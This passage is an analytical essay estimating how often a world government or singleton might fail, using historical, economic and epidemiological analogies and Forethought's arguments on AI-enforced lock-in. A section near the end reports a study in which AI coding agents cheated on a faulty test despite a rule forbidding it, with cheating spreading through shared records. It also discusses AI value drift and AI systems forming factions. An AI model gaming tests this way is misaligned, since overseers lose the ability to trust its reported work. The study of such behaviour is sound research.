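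It is puzzling that the American mines had not acted sooner. Workers who wanted easier jobs could have had them without also leaving expensive machines idle. Schmitz suggests that workers and managers may have disagreed about how to divide the gains from reform, or may not have trusted one another to keep a bargain. A world government's agencies and provinces could easily have the same problem.

### Companies sheltered from competition

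Exits from the hard-disk industry offer a closer test of the risk of death than the takeover studies or the iron mines, which don't measure that risk directly. Of the 171 companies that made disk drives between 1956 and 1998, 157 left the market. Companies with no domestic competitors became more likely to leave the longer they stayed. Small companies that faced an average amount of competition also became more likely to leave at first, but their risk fell after some years.

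The theory behind this pattern is called the Red Queen, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. When one company improves, its competitors lose sales and have to improve too, which then puts pressure on the first company. Large companies gained no clear protection from the experience of competing, perhaps because their size reduced the pressure to learn.

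Competition can produce this result by eliminating weak companies, which leaves the remaining ones stronger on average even if none of them learned anything. In the earlier example, the states that survived dangerous neighbours were more robust for the same reason. The disk-drive figures cannot fully separate learning from selection. Competition also had an immediate downside, since in one version of the analysis each additional domestic rival making similar drives raised a company's risk of leaving the market by about 7%.

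A world authority that had defeated its rivals might not keep whatever strength it had gained from competing with them. Failures among Illinois banks fit a theory in which recent competition makes an organisation safer, while lessons from the distant past harm it because conditions have changed. A related theory holds that organisations strengthened by competition are well adapted to one setting but do badly in a new one, and that their managers overestimate their ability to change because they have won so often. A world authority would face a new setting of this kind, since ruling without enemies would be a very different task from defeating them.

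### Innovation under strong and weak competition

*Competition and Innovation*, by Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), found that patenting by British companies increased with competition up to a point and then declined. The paper's explanation is that companies level with their rivals innovate to get ahead, while those that have fallen behind have less reason to catch up when competition is fierce, because they would earn little even if they did. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, supports both parts of this explanation with laboratory experiments, in which stronger competition led players who were level to invest more in research and players who were behind to invest less.

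Researchers disagree about how general the inverted U between competition and innovation is. Correa re-examined the data in 2011 and found that the curve reported by Aghion and colleagues did not hold. Gelman (2025), in *Reanalysis of "Competition and Innovation"*, found that it did, but that the result was sensitive to the assumption that all industries follow the same curve. A Japanese replication, also called *Competition and Innovation*, found an inverted U in data from 1964 to 2006 using a simple model, but the shape became fragile when the relationship could differ between decades and industries. Among American manufacturers listed on the stock market, stronger competition was associated with slightly less innovation.

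A world authority would have no competition, so only that end of the curve matters here. The inverted U implies little innovation there, while the American result would imply no loss of innovation. Both are extrapolations beyond most of the data, since nearly every industry has at least a few firms.

People under a world authority could also keep inventing even if the government stagnated. Companies and universities would still compete unless the authority stopped them. The authority could buy a new vaccine from a company, but not a better way to settle a dispute over succession.

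### Olson on interest groups

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that long periods of stability slow a country's economic growth. Interest groups such as cartels, unions and professional associations are hard to organise, because each potential member would rather let others do the work. But once formed, they tend to last, so a country with stable borders and no upheavals accumulates more of them.

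These groups have little reason to care about the damage they do. If a group's members earn 1% of national income, they bear only about 1% of the cost of a policy that makes the country poorer. They gain from a tariff or a licensing rule even when it costs everyone else fifty times what it brings them. As such rules accumulate, the economy adopts new technology more slowly.

Olson pointed to the decades after the Second World War, when West Germany and Japan grew quickly and Britain grew slowly. Dictatorship, defeat and occupation had destroyed many interest groups in both fast-growing countries, while Britain's had survived. But West Germany and Japan were also rebuilding from ruins and adopting technology that richer countries already used, and either could explain much of the difference in growth.

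Later tests have had mixed results. Jac Heckelman reviewed the evidence after 25 years and found that more studies supported the theory than contradicted it, although support was far from universal. Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer compared 29 market economies in 1997 and found no clear link between group membership and economic growth.

Even if Olson was right, having rivals is not enough to stop interest groups from accumulating. Britain had powerful enemies for most of its modern history and still accumulated them, because it kept winning its major wars. In Olson's account, defeat removes these groups. A world authority without rivals would lose that remedy, but many states in the running example do not survive defeat.

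Slow growth is also less dangerous without rivals. A state that grows at 1% a year while its neighbour grows at 4% will be far weaker than that neighbour within a few decades. A world authority has no rival to fall behind, although its provinces may fight harder over income that hardly grows.

Forming a world authority could weaken interest groups at first. Olson argued that joining several territories into one market exposes local cartels to outside competition, as happened when the German customs union removed internal tariffs in the nineteenth century. The benefit would be temporary if groups then organised on a world scale, since there would be no larger market left to join. But a group that included most of the population would suffer most of the harm caused by its own demands, so Olson expected such broad groups to behave more responsibly.

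### Tainter on collapse in a power vacuum

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave a different reason to expect trouble for institutions without rivals. Societies solve problems by adding officials, rules and specialists. The early additions bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources and achieve less. Eventually a society can use so many resources to maintain itself that it has few left for an emergency. It may then collapse, which Tainter defines as a rapid loss of complexity.

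A state surrounded by equals rarely collapses, because a neighbour absorbs it once it weakens. As the Byzantine Empire declined, for example, the Ottomans took its land and governed it themselves. Tainter concluded that collapse happens only in a power vacuum, where no competitor is strong enough to take over. Groups of competing states can also collapse together when all of them have exhausted themselves trying to keep up with one another, as the Mycenaean kingdoms of Greece did.

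Conquest and collapse are competing risks, because a state that has been absorbed by a rival can no longer collapse on its own. In a system of equal rivals, they usually absorb a weakened state before it collapses. Historians would therefore find many conquests and few collapses, and might wrongly infer that the states were in little danger of collapsing. If the rivals disappeared, more weakened states would collapse, even if states weakened no more often than before.

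An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose healthy states have an annual hazard of 0.3% for conquest and 0.2% for internal failure, and 0.5% of them become weak each year. Weak states have hazards of 8% and 2%. After the first few decades, weak states make up about one in twenty survivors but suffer 60% of the conquests. The average hazards settle at almost exactly 0.7% for conquest and 0.3% for internal failure, as in the running example.

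| | Failed from any cause within 100 years | Average internal hazard after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| With rivals | 61% | 0.30% |
| Without rivals, weak states never recover | 36% | 0.59% |
| Without rivals, 5% of weak states recover each year | 27% | 0.33% |

In the second row, the internal hazard nearly doubles because weak states survive longer. Any state can become weak in this example, so a world authority could also weaken and then collapse. The earlier example of robust and fragile states did not apply to a single institution because each state kept the same hazards for life.

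The third row shows the result if peace gives weak states a chance to recover that they lacked among rivals, perhaps because they can stop paying for defence. Recovery at that rate brings the risk of failure almost back to the 26% from simple deletion. Tainter's argument is therefore most worrying if decline is hard to reverse, as he believed it usually is once extra complexity takes more resources than it yields.

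Some recent cases seem to contradict Tainter's theory but can be reconciled with it. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991 although Ethiopia and Kenya were next door. The norm against conquest discouraged them from absorbing it, which created a kind of artificial vacuum. The Soviet Union broke up while it had a powerful rival, but most of its republics kept functioning governments, so this was not a full collapse in Tainter's sense. These explanations are reasonable, but they show how flexible the terms are. A historian who knows that a state collapsed can nearly always argue that no neighbour could have taken it over.

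### Audits, drills and competition from inside

A world authority could try to create the pressure that rivals used to supply. Governments already do this on a small scale when they send inspectors to check on local officials or make contractors bid against one another.

Audits can work well when the auditor has power over the people being audited. The economist Benjamin Olken tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. In some villages, the government raised the chance of an audit from about 4% to certainty. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. The share of spending unaccounted for was about eight percentage points lower in the villages certain of an audit. But the national government had power over the village officials, and nobody would have such power over a world authority's leaders.

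Another problem with drills is that the institution being tested usually runs them, so it can start again after a defeat, which a real enemy would not allow. In 2002 the American armed forces held a war game called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired general playing the enemy, sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next.

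Even an honest drill helps only if somebody acts on the result. In 2016 Britain rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found that its plans were inadequate. By June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. Britain had foreign rivals throughout this period. Rivals push a state to maintain its army and its tax system, but they may do little for its hospitals, and losing rivals cannot cause the decay of a capacity they never helped maintain.

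Competition between provinces creates stronger incentives, but it can reward officials for reporting success rather than achieving it. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to report enormous harvests. The central government used those reports to decide how much grain to take, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. A ministry in the capital may have to rely on a province's own figures, whereas an invasion would show whether the province could feed its troops.

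An internal competitor can also be too strong. A province with its own army and taxes would put pressure on the centre, but it could break away. Disarming it would weaken the pressure. The guardianship dilemma has the same structure, with an army in place of the province.

Elections avoid part of this difficulty because voters can replace a government while the institution continues, much as new owners at Robe River replaced the managers and kept the mine. Elections work only as long as the people in office accept the result, and an incumbent takeover of the kind Svolik studied can end them.

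## Setting a failure rate for a singleton

No singleton has ever existed, so nobody can count how often they fail. An analyst has to estimate the rate from the record of ordinary states, in six steps: take a historical failure rate, remove conquest, choose a range of substitution fractions, adjust the internal hazards for the singleton's design, add dangers that no state has faced, and average over the remaining uncertainty. For the illustrative institution, the first two steps give a 26% risk of failure within a century.

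The choice of historical rate can matter as much as any later step. The empires Ciliberti studied ended at a rate of about 0.34% a year from all causes. If conquest accounted for 70% of those endings, removing it would leave a hazard of about 0.1% a year, or a 10% risk over a century. Starting instead from the rate of regime change would make failure within a century almost certain. The running example uses 1%, an invented figure between the two, so its results show how much each assumption changes the answer but do not forecast how long a real institution would last.

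### A range of substitution fractions

If s is the substitution fraction, the internal hazard without rivals is 0.3% + 0.7% × s. The fraction can't fall below −0.43, where the internal hazard reaches zero, but it has no upper limit.

| Substitution fraction | Internal hazard, per year | Failed within 100 years | Evidence that points this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.16% | 15% | Revolutions after lost wars and war debts; rivals who blocked reform in Poland-Lithuania; coups in states with dangerous neighbours |
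| 0 | 0.30% | 26% | HPV vaccination; the low rate of break-up and collapse since 1945 |
| 0.25 | 0.475% | 38% | Weak states behind fixed borders; generals with a large army and no enemy |
| 0.5 | 0.65% | 48% | Meningitis strains after PCV7; Tainter's argument about power vacuums |
| 1 | 1.0% | 63% | Pneumococcal disease among older adults in England; one explanation of Lemke's results for developing countries |

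For the fraction to be −0.2, rivals would have to cause 47% of internal failures, even if fear of an enemy had never restrained any faction. If the other internal failures became 30% more frequent once the enemy was gone, rivals would have to cause 59%. Nobody has measured this share, and it is probably lower for strong states, which a world authority would probably come from.

Zero has the most direct support, though only for break-up and collapse. For those failures, 0.25 is near the highest value consistent with the record. It is harder to choose a value for coups, because the guardianship model doesn't predict how many more there would be without an enemy.

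The two highest fractions rest largely on bacteria, which are a loose analogy for a singleton. Tainter's argument gives about 0.4 in the invented example where weakened states never recover, and much less if some do. Lemke's results can also be explained without substitution. These two rows deserve some weight, but less than the others.

### Whether losing rivals multiplies a hazard or adds one

The founders of a singleton could try to make it safer than any state. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain different societies and regional diversity within it, so that one bad policy would not ruin everyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a de facto world government. This unfinished research note favours a coalition of democratic governments, in which the other members could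 oppose any that turned authoritarian. It also favours fixed voting weights, because a country could otherwise seize power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

The note also proposes that the first arrangement expire after some years, when its members would negotiate a new one. This would make it harder for an early mistake to become permanent. But an expiry date gives members a chance to leave, so it could reduce the risk of a takeover while increasing the risk of a break-up.

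Suppose that measures like these cut the internal hazard a hundredfold, from 0.3% to 0.003% a year. The effect of having no rivals then depends on whether it multiplies the hazards that remain or adds a new one. If d is the fraction of the internal hazard that the design leaves in place, the two possibilities are:

Multiplicative: 0.3% × d × m

Additive: 0.3% × d + a

Here m is the factor by which the loss of rivals multiplies the hazard, and a is the number of percentage points it adds. The table compares a 3.3-fold rise, which would replace all of an ordinary institution's conquest hazard, with an addition of 0.175 percentage points, which would replace a quarter of it.

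| Internal hazard before any substitution | Failed within 100 years, no substitution | With a 3.3-fold rise | With 0.175 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% a year | 26% | 63% | 38% |
| 0.003% a year | 0.3% | 1% | 16% |

The multiplication raises the ordinary institution's risk more than the addition does. For the well-designed institution, the multiplication hardly matters, but the addition raises the risk more than fiftyfold. A low substitution fraction is therefore not necessarily reassuring for a singleton with an excellent design.

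Complacency mostly multiplies the risk that the design leaves in place. Neglected grain stores might make each severe famine four times as likely to destroy an institution, but if the design had made such famines a hundred times rarer, the extra risk would still be tiny. The exception is complacency about the design itself. If the hundredfold reduction depends on inspectors and they stop working, the hazard may return to 0.3%, a rise of almost 0.3 percentage points. A founder can't remove this danger by making the design stronger, unless the stronger design also needs less upkeep.

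Factions can take either form, depending on what the design leaves them to fight with. In the guardianship example, a general with a large army changes sides when the outside threat becomes weak enough. This opens a new route to failure, which good courts or full granaries don't close. A general with a small enough army stays loyal at any level of threat, so there is no coup risk for the enemy's disappearance to multiply.

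Stagnation comes closest to a pure addition, because it leaves an institution exposed to dangers that its designers never considered. The addition should also grow as the world changes. If the annual hazard from new dangers starts at zero and rises by 0.002 percentage points each year, the well-designed institution has a 10% chance of failing in its first century and a 33% chance of failing within two centuries.

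Historical data could hardly confirm an annual hazard as low as 0.003%. As a rule of thumb, n years of observation without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only hazards above 3/n a year. Ruling out hazards above 0.003% would therefore take 100,000 institution-years without a failure. All the world's states combined have accumulated only about 12,000 since 1945, so an estimate this low has to come from an argument about how the institution works.

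### Averaging over uncertain rates and arguments

An analyst who is unsure of the hazard should calculate survival at each possible rate and then average the results. Averaging the rates first can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the odds are even between 0.16% and 1% a year, the rates in the top and bottom rows of the table of substitution fractions. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is

½ × e^(−1.6) + ½ × e^(−10) ≈ 10%

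The average of the two rates is 0.58% a year, which would give the institution an e^(−5.8), or 0.3%, chance of lasting the millennium. Using the average is an error because the institution faces one rate or the other for the whole period. At 1% it will almost certainly be gone by the end, while at 0.16% it has a one-in-five chance of lasting.

An institution's survival is also evidence about its failure rate. If it survives 500 years, there is a 98.5% chance that it has the lower hazard, and the best estimate of its hazard for the following year falls from 0.58% to 0.17%. The error from averaging the hazards instead of the survival probabilities is much smaller over a single century, when it gives a survival probability of 56% instead of the correct 61%.

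An animal that stores food without knowing how likely others are to steal it faces the same problem. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes Sozou's result that uncertainty about a constant hazard can produce a survival curve that is not exponential. If the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). With an average hazard of 0.3% a year, this gives a 25% chance of lasting 1,000 years, compared with 5% if the hazard is known to be exactly 0.3%.

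Analysts should also allow for the possibility that their argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the reasoning behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(failure) = P(failure if sound) × P(sound) + P(failure if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the real probability is just over one in a million. They don't think flawed arguments are rare, and cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many mistakes never lead to a retraction.

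The formula raises the estimated risk for the well-designed singleton almost tenfold. The design argument gives a 0.3% risk of failure within a century. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk in that case is 26%, the combined risk is 2.9%. The correction matters far less for an estimate that is already high. Ord and colleagues note that errors could lie in either direction, but when an estimate is close to zero, nearly every alternative is higher. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion would reduce the correction.

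### The case that AI could remove the old causes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed argument for a hazard near zero in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and argue that institutions built on it could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a constant hazard of about 0.00007% a year, roughly one four-thousandth of the illustrative internal hazard. They claim that such an institution would be feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

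They consider four reasons why governments have been unstable.

| Past source of instability | Example | How AI or a unified world could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire | A world government leaves nobody outside to intervene |
| Ageing and death | A successor with different views from the old leader's | AI systems need not age, and copies can replace any that an accident destroys |
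| New technologies that favour new values | The printing press and the spread of Protestantism | A dominant institution is too far ahead for a new technology to help its opponents overtake it |
| Internal rebellion | A coup by the army, or a revolt that the army fails to stop | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and officials, and watch everyone else |

Finnveden and colleagues divide rebellion into two kinds. In the first, essential supporters turn against the state or stand aside, which could not happen if loyal machines did their work. In the second, rebels win even though the supporters stay loyal, which would be implausible against an institution with overwhelming power. In the extreme case, one AI system could watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be feasible in an economy with far more AI systems than people, although they expect much less surveillance to be enough.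 They also note that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let its population change things by voting.

The institution would also have to keep its goals, and preventing copying errors is the easier part of that. If it stores information in several copies and corrects each one by majority vote, the chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Spreading the copies around the world protects them against local disasters.

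The harder problem is value drift, a gradual change in what the AI systems aim for. Error correction can't prevent it, because a system can store its data perfectly and still change as it learns. An AI system that runs an institution must learn new facts and adjust its habits of thought. If its values are spread through those habits, as they seem to be in humans, some of what it learns could change its values. The concepts people used to state the goal may also change in meaning.

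Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could counter internal drift by frequently resetting its systems to a tested state, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and reviving copies of the original system to judge difficult cases. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. But they are less certain of this than of their other claims, and admit that they have not identified and ruled out every possible source of drift. They also say that nobody has yet solved the problem of giving advanced AI the intended goals in the first place.

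Their last resort is for the institution to reduce drift by stopping all technological and social change, so that its systems never meet an unfamiliar dilemma. They acknowledge that the institution might then not develop the technology to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. A more immediate problem would arise if diseases or the climate kept changing while the institution's defences stayed the same.

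### Freer neighbours and totalitarian states

One of their examples of foreign influence comes from Bryan Caplan, the economist who thought an unageing Stalin would probably still be in power. On Econlib (2005), he described a dilemma for totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of their subjects' lives. Such a government lasts only if each leader's successor is equally committed. But while freer states exist, it has to expose potential successors to demoralising outside influences, or it will fall dangerously far behind its rivals.

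The Soviet Union is Caplan's main case. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his argument that news of better conditions elsewhere led new leaders to relax their control. Caplan also wrote on Econlib (2010) that Gorbachev's generation of half-hearted Communists was not ruthless enough to keep power, and that Stalin would have survived in the same position.

If Caplan is right, removing freer rivals lowers the internal hazard of a totalitarian singleton, which supports a negative substitution fraction. But the evidence comes from very few regimes, and North Korea, one of the best known, has survived for decades beside a freer and far richer neighbour. *Saving Socialism* (2026) attributes its survival partly to dynastic succession and severe limits on information, and describes how the country's leaders used the Soviet collapse to present a hereditary handover as necessary.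 So a totalitarian government can sometimes manage the dilemma without removing its rivals. Caplan's argument also has little bearing on a democratic singleton, whose leaders would not need to hide a better system from their successors.

On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. At a known internal hazard of 0.3% a year, only 5% of such governments would last that long, so one would have to be almost certain to emerge for his estimate to be right. At 0.16% a year, 20% would last, and the chance of one emerging would have to be about 25%. Caplan must therefore expect a much lower hazard than simple deletion gives, or think that a world totalitarian government is very likely.

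80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower than Caplan's 5%. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since 80,000 Hours treats the 5% as the risk of perpetual totalitarianism, while Caplan was estimating the risk of totalitarianism lasting at least a thousand years.

### Removing causes one by one

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman remove one source of instability after another, which resembles cause deletion but does not strictly require the causes to be independent. If every possible cause of failure had a hazard of zero under the new conditions, the total hazard would be zero however the causes had influenced one another in the past. Independence matters when some causes remain, because their past rates may no longer apply once the others are gone.

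Finnveden and colleagues' argument needs a complete list of the causes of instability, and remedies that don't create new ones. But they say their four sources are not meant to be exhaustive or mutually exclusive. They use the list to argue that the instability of past governments is weak evidence against stable ones in the future. The list is good enough for that purpose, but claiming a hazard close to zero would require evidence that nothing important is missing.

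The causes of failure also overlap. If Caplan is right, removing foreign rivals makes succession safer too, so an analyst who treated foreign threats and succession separately would overestimate the remaining hazard. But the remedies rely on the same kind of AI system to command the army, watch for rebels and preserve the institution's goals. A hidden flaw in those systems could bring back several of the old dangers at once.

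Independence also matters for the remedies that rely on majority votes. Suppose an institution asks five AI systems to judge a case, and each is wrong 10% of the time.

| How the errors are related | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Each system errs independently | 0.9% |
| All five share the same flaw | 10% |
| Any single error persuades all the others | 41% |

In the last case, the panel is much less reliable than one system working alone. Finnveden and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for large disruptions. They suggest giving copies somewhat different backgrounds before they vote, which should make their errors less alike. They also suggest letting copies discuss a case. Recording the votes before the discussion would be safer, since an error could otherwise spread between copies.

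### Complacency and faction among AI systems

An institution can become complacent even if its AI systems never become bored or lazy. The systems' supervisors could keep using old tests after the dangers had changed, or accept any work that passed an automatic check. The institution would then appear to be inspecting itself while learning less and less from the inspections.

Factions could form without personal ambition. Copies that began with the same goal might interpret it differently after years of different work, and then resist one another's decisions. Finnveden and colleagues mention this danger and recommend a central source of interpretation, although they recognise that it could become a single point of failure. Copies of human minds could have a more familiar problem, since each might care more about its own happiness than about the others'.

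*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence about how misconduct spreads among present AI systems. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, using six leading commercial models. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

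When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In the teams' first round, when the record was empty, a third cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. An automatic check can therefore weaken a written rule even before any agent has seen another cheat.

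An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats in the record later cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and may also learn a method that works. Even a rejected cheat shows them the method. When Vaid planted a single persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%.

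Other results give more support to the remedies that Finnveden and colleagues propose. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat and then moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% broke the rule on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so resetting the system removed most of the effect. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival model did, so a model's good record in one setting may not carry over to another.

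These results show that errors among current AI agents are not always independent, but they don't provide a failure rate for a singleton. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and cheating on a test is very different from overthrowing an institution. Future systems could be much more resistant to bad examples, or influence one another in ways that are harder to detect.

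### Dangers that no state has faced

Some failures could happen only to an institution that governs everyone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that, among threats from opponents, they are most uncertain about cybersecurity. A single attack might cause worldwide damage if power were sufficiently centralised, whereas separate states with different systems would be unlikely to fail together.

Natural disasters add much less. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of natural events causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation this century is about one in 10,000. That is about 0.0001% a year, which is small even compared with a designed hazard of 0.003%. A singleton could also fail in a lesser disaster, as ordinary states have. An alien civilisation could become a rival, but Finnveden and colleagues cite models suggesting that a first encounter is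 probably billions of years away.

Nobody knows how large the new hazards would be in total. If they added 0.05 percentage points a year, the illustrative institution's risk over a century would rise from 26% to 30%. The well-designed institution's risk would rise from 0.3% to 5%, and nearly all of that 5% would come from causes with no historical record.

### A worked estimate

The six steps can now produce a single figure, though it depends on some subjective weights. Suppose an analyst assigns probabilities of 20%, 30%, 25%, 15% and 10% to the five substitution fractions, from −0.2 to 1, and adds 0.05 points a year for new dangers. The analyst also allows a one-in-five chance that the founders find a design that cuts the internal hazard to 0.003% a year and prevents any substitution.

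| Assumptions so far | Failed within 100 years | Survived 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Historical rate of 1% a year | 63% | 0.005% |
| Conquest removed | 26% | 5% |
| Five substitution fractions averaged | 34% | 6% |
| New dangers added | 37% | 4% |
| One-in-five chance of the very safe design | 31% | 15% |

The estimate for a century is not very sensitive to the weights. Giving all five fractions equal probability would raise it from 34% to 38%. The estimate for a millennium depends mostly on whether the design works. In the last row, about four-fifths of the chance of surviving 1,000 years comes from the one case in five where it does. Someone who doubted that such a design was possible would put the chance of surviving that long at about 4%, while someone convinced by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would put it at 59%, or higher if they expected no new dangers.

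### The cost of a failure

A failure rate doesn't measure how much damage a failure would do. When an ordinary state fails, its people may be able to flee across a border, and neighbours or successor governments can restore order. A singleton has no neighbours and might have no successor ready to take over, a problem Bostrom describes by saying that "all the eggs are in one basket". This could make its failure much more damaging without making it any more frequent.

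Suppose the world consists of 150 equal states, each with a total hazard of 1% a year. In a typical year, one or two fail, and the average person has a 1% chance of living through a failure. A singleton with a hazard of 0.3% a year would lower that chance. But if the states fail independently, there is practically no chance that all 150 will fail in the same century, while the singleton has a 26% chance of failing everywhere at once during that time.

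The harm would depend on the kind of failure. A palace coup might leave the courts, hospitals and power stations running, while a general collapse might leave nobody able to run them. Founders could limit the damage from a collapse by making sure that each province could govern itself in an emergency. However, this could also make a break-up more likely, because such a province would find it easier to secede.
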